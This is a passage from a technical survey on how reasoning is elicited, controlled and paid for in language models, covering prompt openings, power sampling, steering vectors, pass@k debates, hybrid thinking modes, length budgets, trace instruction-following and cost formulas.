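The word "Okay" contains no information about how to solve a problem, so its effect probably comes from the text that followed it in the training data. The data for Olmo-3-7B's mid-training, a late stage of base model training that uses selected data, included synthetic reasoning traces, and 83% of them began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by editing the mid-training data and retraining the model from an earlier checkpoint.

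One version of the training data had "chicken" in place of every "okay". When responses were forced to begin with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data scored 2.4% on MATH-500, and the model trained on the edited data scored 37.2%. On one factorization problem, the first model invented a question about chicken nuggets, while the second solved the problem. In other contexts, the second model still used "chicken" to mean a bird or food.

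"Okay" still worked after this edit, scoring 38.3%, probably because the model had learned the association before mid-training. But the model had almost stopped choosing it. The probability of "Okay" after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. A further edit put "Okay," in front of short questions in the data. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

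Wang and colleagues made a similar edit to instructions, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data. Accuracy then rose from 6% to 17% with the prompt "Think duck duck goose", and from 12% to 15% with "Think step by step". The scores are low partly because these runs used only 10 billion tokens of mid-training data, a tenth of the original amount. A full-length run with "chicken" showed the same effect at higher accuracy. "Think step by step" may therefore work partly because of the text that usually follows it, and not only because of its meaning.

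The edits also change what it means for reasoning to be "already in the base model". Olmo-3-7B was trained on many reasoning traces before any reinforcement learning, so the edits don't show that ordinary web text alone would produce the same ability. The model may have learned much of its reasoning at that earlier stage.

None of the openings Wang and colleagues tested was effective for Llama-3.1-8B. They also studied only reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Most thinking models go through several stages of training, which may add abilities that no opening can bring out.

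### Finding reasoning by sampling differently

Changing how tokens are chosen can also bring out reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) tested PaLM-2 Large, which often answered immediately when it took the most probable token at every step. When it started with its second, third or a lower-ranked choice of first token and then continued as usual, it wrote out its reasoning in many cases. The model was also more confident of its final answer after reasoning this way, so its confidence can be used to choose among the responses.

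In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) improved a base model's responses by sampling whole responses in proportion to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the model's own probability of response y and α is usually 4. This favours responses that were already likely. It differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each choice of token separately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Okay" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to one possible continuation, while "Answer" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three, each with a total probability of 0.2. With α = 2, power sampling gives "Okay" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and "Answer" a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so "Okay" becomes more likely than "Answer". Lowering the temperature to the matching value, 1/α = 0.5, gives them weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, which makes "Answer" even more likely than before.

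Karan and Du can only approximate this distribution. Their method extends the response by 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing its probability with that of the old one. It repeats the rewriting ten times before extending the response again. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA Diamond |
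|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500, but lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%. Much of the gap between the base and trained models on this test therefore came from sampling the base model too randomly.

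Power sampling also produced about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster by building several responses in parallel. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain, so their method does most of its rewriting there.

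### Learning when to use a behaviour

If base models already have useful ways of reasoning, reinforcement learning may teach them when to use each one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild thinking models on this principle. They sorted the sentences in thinking models' traces into 5 to 15 categories by the network's internal activity, then trained a vector for each category. Adding a vector to the base model's internal state pushes the model towards the corresponding behaviour, such as checking a result.

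In the rebuilt model, the base model writes the text. Wherever the thinking model would choose a different next token, the thinking model's internal state selects a category, and the matching vector steers the base model. This closed an average of 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four models distilled from R1. The learned directions matter, because random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

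The 76% is an average over easy and hard cases. For the two largest models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 90% of the gap on GSM8K but only 49% to 60% on the two harder tests. The low figure for distilled models could mean that distillation taught them new behaviours, as Venhoff and colleagues believe, or that the method failed to find the right vectors.

### The choices after the opening

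*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these explanations on the same models, using harder problems. GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The table lists some changes to the base model's output and how much of that gain each recovered.

| Change to the base model's output | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
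| Also take its own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7 | 51% |
| Take the trained model's top choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5 | Negative |

The models disagree at a position if their most probable next tokens differ, which happened at about 4% of positions. Every response in the third row also began with "Alright", so the later choices added more than the opening. Power sampling, which had helped on MATH-500, did no better on AIME than always taking the most probable token.

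The later choices were mostly ordinary changes of wording, which made up three-quarters of the borrowed tokens in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Opening and pause words and the prefix "Re" made up under 3%. In one response, the trained model supplied "Wait" just after a total of 809, and the base model then checked for double counting. A fixed rule inserts "Wait" whether or not such a check is needed, which may be why forcing the word did so much harm.

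Four percent is still about 250 tokens in a response of average length. The trained model also had to process every position to find them, so the method relies on that model throughout the response.

Wang and colleagues found that an opening matched reinforcement learning even on AIME 2024, so harder problems can't fully explain why "Alright" recovered only 35% here. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model and allowed 8,192 tokens per response instead of about 32,000, which may have cut off some of the longer traces that the opening encourages. Neither study tests which difference matters. Together, the results suggest that an opening can account for much of the gain in some models but not all.

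The experiment does not show that the base model could never make the decisions mentioned in the paper's subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", because a token the model does not rank first may still rank second. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that training created reasoning the base model lacked.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models many attempts at each problem to see which ones they could solve at all. In mathematics, coding and problems with images, models trained with reinforcement learning were ahead on one attempt, but base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue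 and colleagues conclude that training makes correct traces easier to sample but adds no new ones, so the base model sets the upper limit.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for Qwen3-4B on AIME, shown here in percent.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained by GRPO | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Base with the trained model's choices | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

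One objection is that a model given many attempts may guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. The samples are small, but the same pattern appeared in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

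The crossover itself is weaker evidence than it looks. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical example, a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%. The fall comes entirely from the second problem, which the model got worse at solving, so it isn't evidence about whether the trained model solves the first problem by a method the base model never used.

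Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's responses under the base model. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to each token of a text. The responses had low perplexity, like those the base model was most likely to write. But this test covered only two problems, and an average can hide rare choices. If a 1,000-token response contains ten tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 1%, these raise its perplexity by less than 5%, yet the chance of sampling all ten is one in 10²⁰. If the gain depends on scattered choices, as Zhang and colleagues found, perplexity could easily miss it.

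Pass@k can't prove that an ability is new, either. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 256 attempts in about 8% of cases. Since a language model gives almost any text some probability, "the base model can't do this" can only mean that it doesn't do it within some number of attempts. That number matters in practice, because 256 attempts are of little use to someone who can't check which one is right.

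In the last row of the table, using the trained model's choices gave a higher pass@256 than either the trained model or the base model achieved by itself. The lead over the trained model was statistically significant, and the lead over the base model was not quite significant. Another limit, then, is that the trained model's own pass@k can understate how useful its choices are, because training also made its responses less varied.

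Pass@k can still detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k tested. Together with the steering results, this suggests that copying a stronger model can add reasoning that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts often does not.

### Longer training, and finetuning first

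Most of these models had fairly short or simple training. Hu and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that trained models can produce solutions absent from the base model. They also describe a theoretical account of why longer training could matter. In this account, training at first mostly strengthens good tokens that the model already samples often. It begins to find better tokens that started out rare only after the common ones are near their maximum.

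To reconcile these results with those of Yue and colleagues, Hu and colleagues point to experiments on artificial reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning taught the model to combine skills on unfamiliar problems when finetuning had first taught it those skills separately, but generalised poorly when finetuning had used complete traces. On this account, training can produce something new by combining existing abilities, so it can't be classed simply as teaching or elicitation.

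Finetuning before reinforcement learning also matters because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will succeed at least once in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts. Several teams therefore developed methods that mix a stronger model's solutions into reinforcement learning, and reported better results than from finetuning followed by reinforcement learning.

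Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of that advantage to faulty comparisons. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, made some finetuning runs learn from only the first part of each batch. Another bug gave some tokens the wrong weight. Fixing both raised the average score of finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 48.3% to 54.0%. The table gives the corrected average mathematics scores in percent. Its two columns use slightly different sets of tests.

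| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on R1's traces | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| The same, then GRPO | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, just 50 steps of GRPO gave 55.6%, close to the result after 500. Its responses shrank from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 during GRPO, whereas R1-Zero's had grown. A model that starts with long traces copied from R1 may have more to gain from shortening them.

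The Llama results are harder to explain as elicitation from the original base model. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for this model, and the mixed methods began with almost no reward and improved slowly. After finetuning on about 46,000 of R1's traces, Llama earned a reward on roughly 60% of its training attempts as soon as GRPO began. Limozin and colleagues believe the traces supplied mathematical knowledge that Llama lacked. The traces may instead have supplied habits such as checking and going back, since Hu and colleagues cite evidence that base models without these habits gain little from reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues did not measure how often the original Llama would succeed over hundreds of attempts, so it may already have had some of the ability.

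## Controllability: switching reasoning on, setting its length and shaping its content

Reinforcement learning makes a model write long reasoning traces by default, but users don't need one for every question. They may want to switch the trace off, limit its length or have it written in a particular language. Finetuning a model on responses with and without traces lets users turn the trace on or off. Reinforcement learning can train the model to keep to a requested length, and software can enforce a limit by cutting the trace short. Users have much less control over how the trace is written, because thinking models don't follow most instructions about it.

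### A switch in one set of weights

A prompt is the easiest kind of control to reverse. If a user deletes "think step by step", the model responds as it did before. Distillation changes the model's weights, so a developer who wants the old behaviour back needs a saved copy of the old weights. Adding the prompt to a distilled model doesn't help and sometimes lowers accuracy, as Wang, Chen and colleagues found.

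A hybrid model learns to answer both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and does one or the other depending on its input. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team trained its largest models to do this.

1. The team finetuned each base model on a small set of long traces.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In 170 steps, this raised the 235-billion-parameter model from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024.
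3. It finetuned the model again on a mixture of thinking and direct responses, a stage it calls thinking-mode fusion. The model from step 2 wrote the thinking responses itself, which helped to preserve what it had learned. The direct responses covered tasks such as coding, translation and role-play.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 tasks and included a reward for using the right mode.

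During fusion, a short flag in the request indicated which mode the model should use. With the thinking flag, the target response to the school problem would have the working inside a marked block, followed by the answer, 1,251, while with the other flag the block before the answer would be empty. Some thinking examples had no flag, which made thinking the default. In long conversations, the team inserted several flags and trained the model to follow the latest one.

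Users can switch off thinking in Qwen3 by writing the `/no_think` flag. Software can also start the response with an empty thinking block, which the model has been trained to recognise, so that it continues as if the thinking had already ended. The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the larger ones, first by trace distillation and then by on-policy distillation.

Switching thinking on makes a large difference on hard problems. The 235-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 with thinking on and 40.1% with it off. On IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, the scores were nearly the same, at 83.4% with thinking on and 83.2% with it off.

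An empty thinking block works best if the model was trained to continue from one. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, whose thinking and direct prompts differ in more than the block. When given the thinking prompt followed by an empty block, these models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video than with their direct prompt.

### Reasoning that leaks into the direct mode

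A model can still reason in its answer when its thinking block is switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B in direct mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that has no thinking mode. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote 4,062 tokens per response and the older model wrote 1,729. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's direct responses contained 646 words such as "wait" and "hmm", while the older model's contained none.

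They also used another model to classify the direct responses of three Qwen3 models, and it labelled 92% to 100% of them as containing reasoning. That figure overstates the problem, because the one prompt they print asks the model to reason step by step, and a worked solution in the answer would count as reasoning even if it contained no second thoughts. The number of "wait" words is a better measure of leakage, and by that measure the leakage was small compared with thinking mode, which produced 83,703 of them on the same test. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) measures separately whether a model gives only an answer and whether it visibly reasons.

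To find out what causes the leak, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained models from Qwen2.5-7B. One, trained only on direct responses, scored 53.1% on MATH-500 with 430 tokens per response. Another, trained on both modes, scored 77.4% in direct mode but used 2,971 tokens. The leak came with a large gain in accuracy, so users who only want the right answer may not mind it, though it will probably bother those who switched thinking off to save money or time.

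Using more training data, a larger share of direct responses and different questions for the two modes all reduced the leak. Training order also mattered. With 20,000 examples, teaching reasoning first and the two modes afterwards shortened direct responses on MATH-500 to 870 tokens, from 2,214 when the model learned everything at once. A recipe that combined these changes cut direct responses from 1,085 tokens to 585 without losing accuracy. The problem persisted in released models, whose direct mode *Path-Lock Expert* (April 2026) described as a softened form of thinking.

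Leakage also affects how researchers should interpret gains from training with thinking off. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, trained three hybrid models this way, using GRPO, supervised finetuning or self-distillation. They treated the difference between each original model's average internal states with thinking on and off as a direction towards thinking. Adding this direction to the original models' internal states, without any training, reproduced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's gain on 120 competition problems.

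They then took nine models that had improved with training and removed the shift that training had caused along this direction. This eliminated between 42% and 79% of the gain. Removing the shift along random directions had almost no effect, so general damage to the network probably doesn't explain the loss. The result supports the October 2026 audit of self-distillation, in which students' direct responses came to resemble thinking mode. Much of the apparent improvement in direct mode comes from eliciting thinking mode, and the switch between the two controls less than it did before training.

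### Cutting a trace short or making it longer

In *s1* (January 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues looked for the simplest way to build a model that becomes more accurate as it thinks for longer. They collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini thinking models write a reasoning trace for each. After removing badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, they chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with longer traces. Only 53.6% of the chosen traces reached a correct answer.

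Finetuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. Finetuning on 1,000 randomly chosen examples raised it to 36.7%, and finetuning on all 59,000 raised it to 53.3%. Muennighoff and colleagues believe that the model could already reason and that finetuning activated this ability.

They controlled the length of the trace with a method called budget forcing, which needs no further training.

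- **To set a maximum,** the software waits until the trace reaches the limit and then inserts the marker that ends thinking. The model has to answer from whatever it has written. On the school problem, it might have got as far as 417 and would have to do the final multiplication in its answer.
- **To set a minimum,** the software blocks the end marker when the model tries to stop, and adds "Wait" to the trace. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" it counted again and found three.

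Adding "Wait" twice raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 53.3%. The best score was 56.7%, with traces of about 7,300 tokens, but the test has only 30 problems, so this was a gain of two correct answers. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops. On MATH-500, adding "Wait" twice left the score at 93.0%.

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a variant of the model on requests for a maximum length, such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens", each paired with a trace that fitted the limit. The table shows the variant's results on AIME 2024 with the request alone and when the software also enforced the limit.

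| Limit requested (tokens) | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of trace, request only | 7,939 | 7,158 | 8,263 | 7,108 | 7,500 |
| Accuracy, request only (%) | 26.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Length of trace, limit enforced | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,031 | 5,664 | 6,330 |
| Accuracy, limit enforced (%) | 3.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 |

The request barely changed the length of the trace. Enforcing a limit of 2,048 tokens cut most of the trace without reducing accuracy, but at 1,024 the model solved only one problem. Other requests also failed. When the model had to use fewer steps, it made each one longer. Telling the original s1 model to think only briefly lengthened its traces from 6,109 tokens to 8,033.

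Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that curves like these mostly show the harm done by cutting traces short. Ordinary models with no training on long traces produced the same kind of curve, because the problems that need the longest solutions fail first. Adding "Wait" brought no steady gain. s1's accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth, as the model changed its answer to a single problem. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student stayed at 77.8% through two "Waits" and almost always repeated its earlier answer. A user who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell when to stop adding "Waits".

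The criticism of budget forcing is fair when the method is used to lengthen traces. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy. But budget forcing still reliably caps trace length, which is often what a user with a limited budget needs.

### Learning to keep to a length

A model can learn to plan for a limit if its reward depends on meeting it. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started with a thinking model of 1.5 billion parameters and added "Think for N tokens" to each training problem, with N chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. They trained it with GRPO for 700 steps on the reward

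r = 1[a = a*] − α · |N − n|

where a is the model's answer, a* the correct one, n the length of the response and α is 0.0003. Suppose the request is for 512 tokens. A correct response of 600 tokens earns 0.97, a correct one of 2,512 tokens earns 0.40, and a wrong one of exactly 512 earns nothing. The model gains by getting closer to the requested length, but giving up a correct answer to do so rarely pays.

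Many users want a maximum instead of an exact length. For them, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model for another 120 steps with a second reward:

r = 1[a = a*] · clip( α · (N − n) + 0.5, 0, 1 )

With the same α and a limit of 2,000 tokens, a correct response earns 0.8 if it uses 1,000 tokens, 0.5 if it uses all 2,000 and 0.2 if it uses 3,000. This rewards the model for saving tokens on easy problems.

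On mathematics, the average length of the first version's responses was within about 3% of the request. Responses that were too long partly offset those that were too short in that average. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel out, was 18%, and another 500 steps of training reduced it to 10%. Control was weaker on unfamiliar tasks, with the average length off by 21% on tests of general reasoning and 41% on MMLU.

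Length control reduced accuracy only slightly, with the exact-length version of L1 scoring about one point below the same model trained without length requests. Across four mathematics tests, the maximum-length version averaged 46.2% with 720 tokens and 48.5% with 866, while GPT-4o averaged 45.6% with 840. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than budget forcing applied to the model it started from. This is probably because L1 had learned to finish within the limit, while budget forcing often stopped the model mid-calculation.

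A longer trace helped L1 solve a problem that asks for the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. The last step is to add 104,976 and 186,624 and take the square root. With 512 tokens, L1 chose the right method but got 391,600 for the sum, so its answer was wrong. With 3,600 tokens, it got 291,600 and the correct answer, 540. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in long responses as in short ones.

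The method also works in a larger production model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both of L1's rewards and limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Budgets and effort settings

Users can set a token budget for Qwen3's reasoning, although the model was not trained to follow one. When the reasoning reaches the budget, the software inserts a sentence in the model's voice saying that time is limited and it must answer now. The Qwen team found that a model trained on both full and empty thinking blocks could also answer from a partial one.

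A token limit that covers the trace and the answer together is riskier, because the trace can use it up before the model answers. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on samples of GSM8K problems under such limits. With 512 tokens, the model scored 60.0% with thinking on and 98.3% with thinking off. With 1,024 tokens, the scores were 88.3% and 98.3%, and with 2,048 both were 92.5%. The 2,048-token sample had only 40 problems and differed from the others, so the apparent fall in accuracy with thinking off means little.

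The right reasoning budget depends on the task. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of Qwen-3.8-Flash agents on a cooperative task involving a simulated bomb. The teams succeeded 20.4% of the time with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Compared with thinking off, capped thinking reduced the number of teams that ran out of time from 75 to 41, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. A short trace apparently helped the agents act in time but not choose the right actions.

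OpenAI and Anthropic let users choose among several levels of reasoning effort instead of setting a number of tokens, as Liu and Honavar noted in September 2026. A level controls length less precisely than a token budget. Muennighoff and colleagues pointed out in early 2025 that OpenAI's documentation for its low, medium and high settings said only that less effort can reduce the number of tokens. *S1Arena-MM* reports that a single line in the prompt sets the effort for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Such a setting is an instruction, so it works only as well as the model has learned to follow it.

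### Instructions about the trace itself

Thinking models follow instructions about their answers far better than instructions about their reasoning traces. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 300 questions, each with one instruction that a program could check. The models complied 57.3% of the time when the instruction applied to the answer and 15.6% when it applied to the trace. The best of them, a thinking version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, complied 78.7% of the time for answers and 25.0% for traces.

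In one case, a user asked DeepSeek-R1 to add 10 and 5 and to reason in fewer than five words. The model began its reasoning by restating the request, which alone exceeded the limit, but its answer was correct.

Compliance varied widely with the instruction. No model wrote its trace in capital letters or in JSON, although GPT-OSS-120B used JSON in 75% of its answers when asked to. Every model complied more often when told which language to reason in, and R1 did so every time. But some of this success required no control. English was one of the seven languages requested, so a model that always reasons in English would comply about a seventh of the time. Similarly, Kwon and colleagues set each word limit so that a model would meet it 20% of the time without adjusting how much it wrote.

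*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, October 2026) attributed much of the problem to how traces begin. Without special instructions, Qwen3-32B began its trace with "Okay" 99.89% of the time and with "Alright" in almost all other cases. Instructions about the trace lowered the probability of "Okay" to 99.40%, raised "Alright" to 0.44%, and raised all other openings combined from less than 0.01% to 0.16%. The instructions clearly affected the model, but a trace in capitals or with numbered sentences has to begin with one of those other openings, which the model would produce only about once in 600 attempts.

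They tested this explanation by banning "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token. Average compliance across eight kinds of instruction rose from 7.8% to 25.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 2.9% to 22.5% for Olmo-3.1-32B-Think. Adding an example of a compliant trace to the prompt raised it further, to 49.0% and 37.4%. Starting the trace with even one suitable token also helped considerably. Once the models had started in a style, they could often continue in it.

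A suitable opening did little, however, to stop a model from using a forbidden word. Across twelve models, those that were good at adding markers or changing style tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out. One possible reason is that models often restate the request in their traces, and restating a ban on a word means writing the word.

Models avoid words much more easily in their answers than in their reasoning. *Don't Say It!* (2026) asked models to describe a word without using certain related words, as in the game Taboo. GPT-OSS-20B complied 97.4% of the time with reasoning on and about 82% with it off. But *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that reasoning first can make them less likely to follow instructions about the answer, because they pay less attention to those instructions while writing it.

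### Why training on outcomes may make traces harder to steer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores the final answer, so two traces that reach 1,251 earn the same reward even if one is in Spanish, as requested, and the other is in English. Training therefore does not favour the trace that followed the instruction. If the model reasons slightly better in its usual style, training will favour that style even when the user has asked for another.

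The same training can also make a favoured opening more common, as Wang, Dravid and colleagues found with "Okay" in Olmo-3-7B. An instruction that could have changed the opening before training is then less likely to work. Reinforcement learning is probably not the only cause, since most of the synthetic traces in the model's earlier training data already began with "Okay". Supervised finetuning on traces that open the same way would have a similar effect.

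If the reward is the problem, rewarding models for controlling their traces should help, and L1 is good evidence that it does. L1 followed requested lengths after 700 training steps in which its reward depended on length, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues' model ignored them even after finetuning on examples. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its traces in one language, which may explain its perfect score on language.

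Finetuning on compliant traces has had less effect so far. Kwon and colleagues used it to raise GPT-OSS-20B's compliance from 11% to 27%. But GLM-5.2, a much larger thinking model, followed 50.0% of Van Deventer and colleagues' instructions with no intervention, and 64.4% when the conversation already contained a compliant trace.

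## Cost of training and of use

Longer reasoning traces cost more because developers pay for every token a model reads or writes. They pay for training once, and for the prompt and the trace on every call. Distilling a long prompt into the weights can save money on each call, but distilling a short request for steps saves almost nothing, because most of the expense is the trace, which the model still writes.

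### A formula for the total

Splitting the cost of each call into its tokens gives the total cost of N calls:

C(N) = C_train + N · [ p_in · (m + q) + p_out · (r + a) ]

As before, C_train is the one-off cost. Each call sends a prompt of m tokens and a question of q tokens, and returns a trace of r tokens and an answer of a tokens. p_in and p_out are the prices of one input token and one output token. OpenAI charges for tokens this way, with a third, lower rate for input it has recently processed. Providers bill the trace as output even when they hide it from the user.

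Suppose input costs $1 per million tokens and output $5, a ratio that matches the current flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The school problem takes about 30 tokens and "Let's think step by step" about six. Olmo-3-7B's correct response had 335 tokens. At these prices the problem costs $0.00003, the instruction $0.000006 and the response $0.001675, so the response accounts for 98% of the total cost.

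Training a model to write the same steps without the instruction would save only the $0.000006 that the instruction costs per call. If the training cost $200, it would take about 33 million calls to recover that. A model that answered in five tokens would save about $0.00165 per call and recover the $200 after about 121,000 calls. However, it would have to answer correctly without the steps, which Yu and colleagues could not achieve on GSM8K.

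### When removing a prompt pays

Distillation saves more per call when it replaces a longer prompt. A 1,000-token prompt at $1 per million tokens costs $0.001 per call, so removing it recovers $200 of training cost after 200,000 calls. In general, the break-even number of calls is C_train / (p_in · m), where C_train is the training cost, p_in is the price per input token, and m is the number of prompt tokens removed. This assumes that the distilled model has the same token prices and writes responses of the same length.

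Prompt caching weakens this case because the provider stores the results of processing a prompt and charges much less to reuse them. Anthropic's price list, *Pricing*, and OpenAI's, *Flagship models*, showed the following discounts in late 2026. The last two columns use the same illustrative prompt and training cost.

| Discount on cached input | Some models that offer it | Prompt cost per call | Calls to recover $200 |
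|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $0.001 | 200,000 |
| 90% | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0001 | 2,000,000 |
| 95% | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.00005 | 4,000,000 |
| 97.5% | Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.000025 | 8,000,000 |

Discounts on cached tokens have grown quickly. In October 2025, Anthropic charged a tenth of the ordinary input price for them. *Claude Model Pricing* (Anthropic, August 2026) lists cached tokens at $1.00 per million for Fable 5 and $0.25 for Fable 5.1, although ordinary input costs $10 per million for both.

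Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to cache a prompt for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. Claude Opus 5 caches only prompts of at least 512 tokens, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so a five-word instruction is too short by itself. A developer who makes one call every two hours can't benefit from Anthropic's cache, although making 200,000 calls at that rate would take about 45 years.

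Some providers charge more to run a finetuned model, which can cancel the saving from a shorter prompt. OpenAI charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens for a finetuned GPT-4.1 mini. The ordinary version costs half as much, at $0.40 and $1.60, according to PE Collective's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026). Removing a 1,000-token prompt saves $0.0004, and the higher output price cancels that saving after 250 tokens of response. A distilled model that writes long traces would cost more per call than the prompted original, however many calls the developer makes. OpenAI has also closed finetuning to new users, who now need an open model or another provider.

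Training can be very cheap. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 406* distils a 245-word prompt with rules for identifying the language of a text. The full recipe trains on 2,100 sentences four times. If these are as short as the tutorial's examples, which average about 28 tokens, training on the resulting 235,000 tokens would cost about $1.20 at OpenAI's rate for GPT-4.1 mini. On-policy distillation needs more hardware. Tianzhu Ye, one of its developers, told VentureBeat that about eight A100 GPUs are enough to reproduce his team's experiments. For a small project, preparing the data and testing the result probably cost more than the computation.

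### Paying for training or for a better prompt

Reinforcement learning on a large model costs much more. DeepSeek estimated that training R1 cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. This includes training R1-Zero but not the base model, which DeepSeek put at about $5.6 million. Spread over ten million calls, the $294,000 adds about three cents to each, and over a billion calls it adds about 0.03 cents. On-policy distillation needs far less computation when a suitable teacher already exists, and a developer can sometimes get a similar gain by improving the prompt.

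Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared automatic prompt improvement with GRPO. Their method works as follows.

1. The model attempts a few training problems with the current prompt. The software records its traces, its scores and any feedback, such as error messages.
2. A language model reads these records, looks for the causes of success and failure, and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt scores higher on the same problems, the software tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.
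4. The next prompt to revise comes from the candidates that have the best score on at least one validation problem. This keeps several strategies alive, whereas always revising the overall leader tended to stall after one early success.

The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores in percent. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on every task.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
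| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
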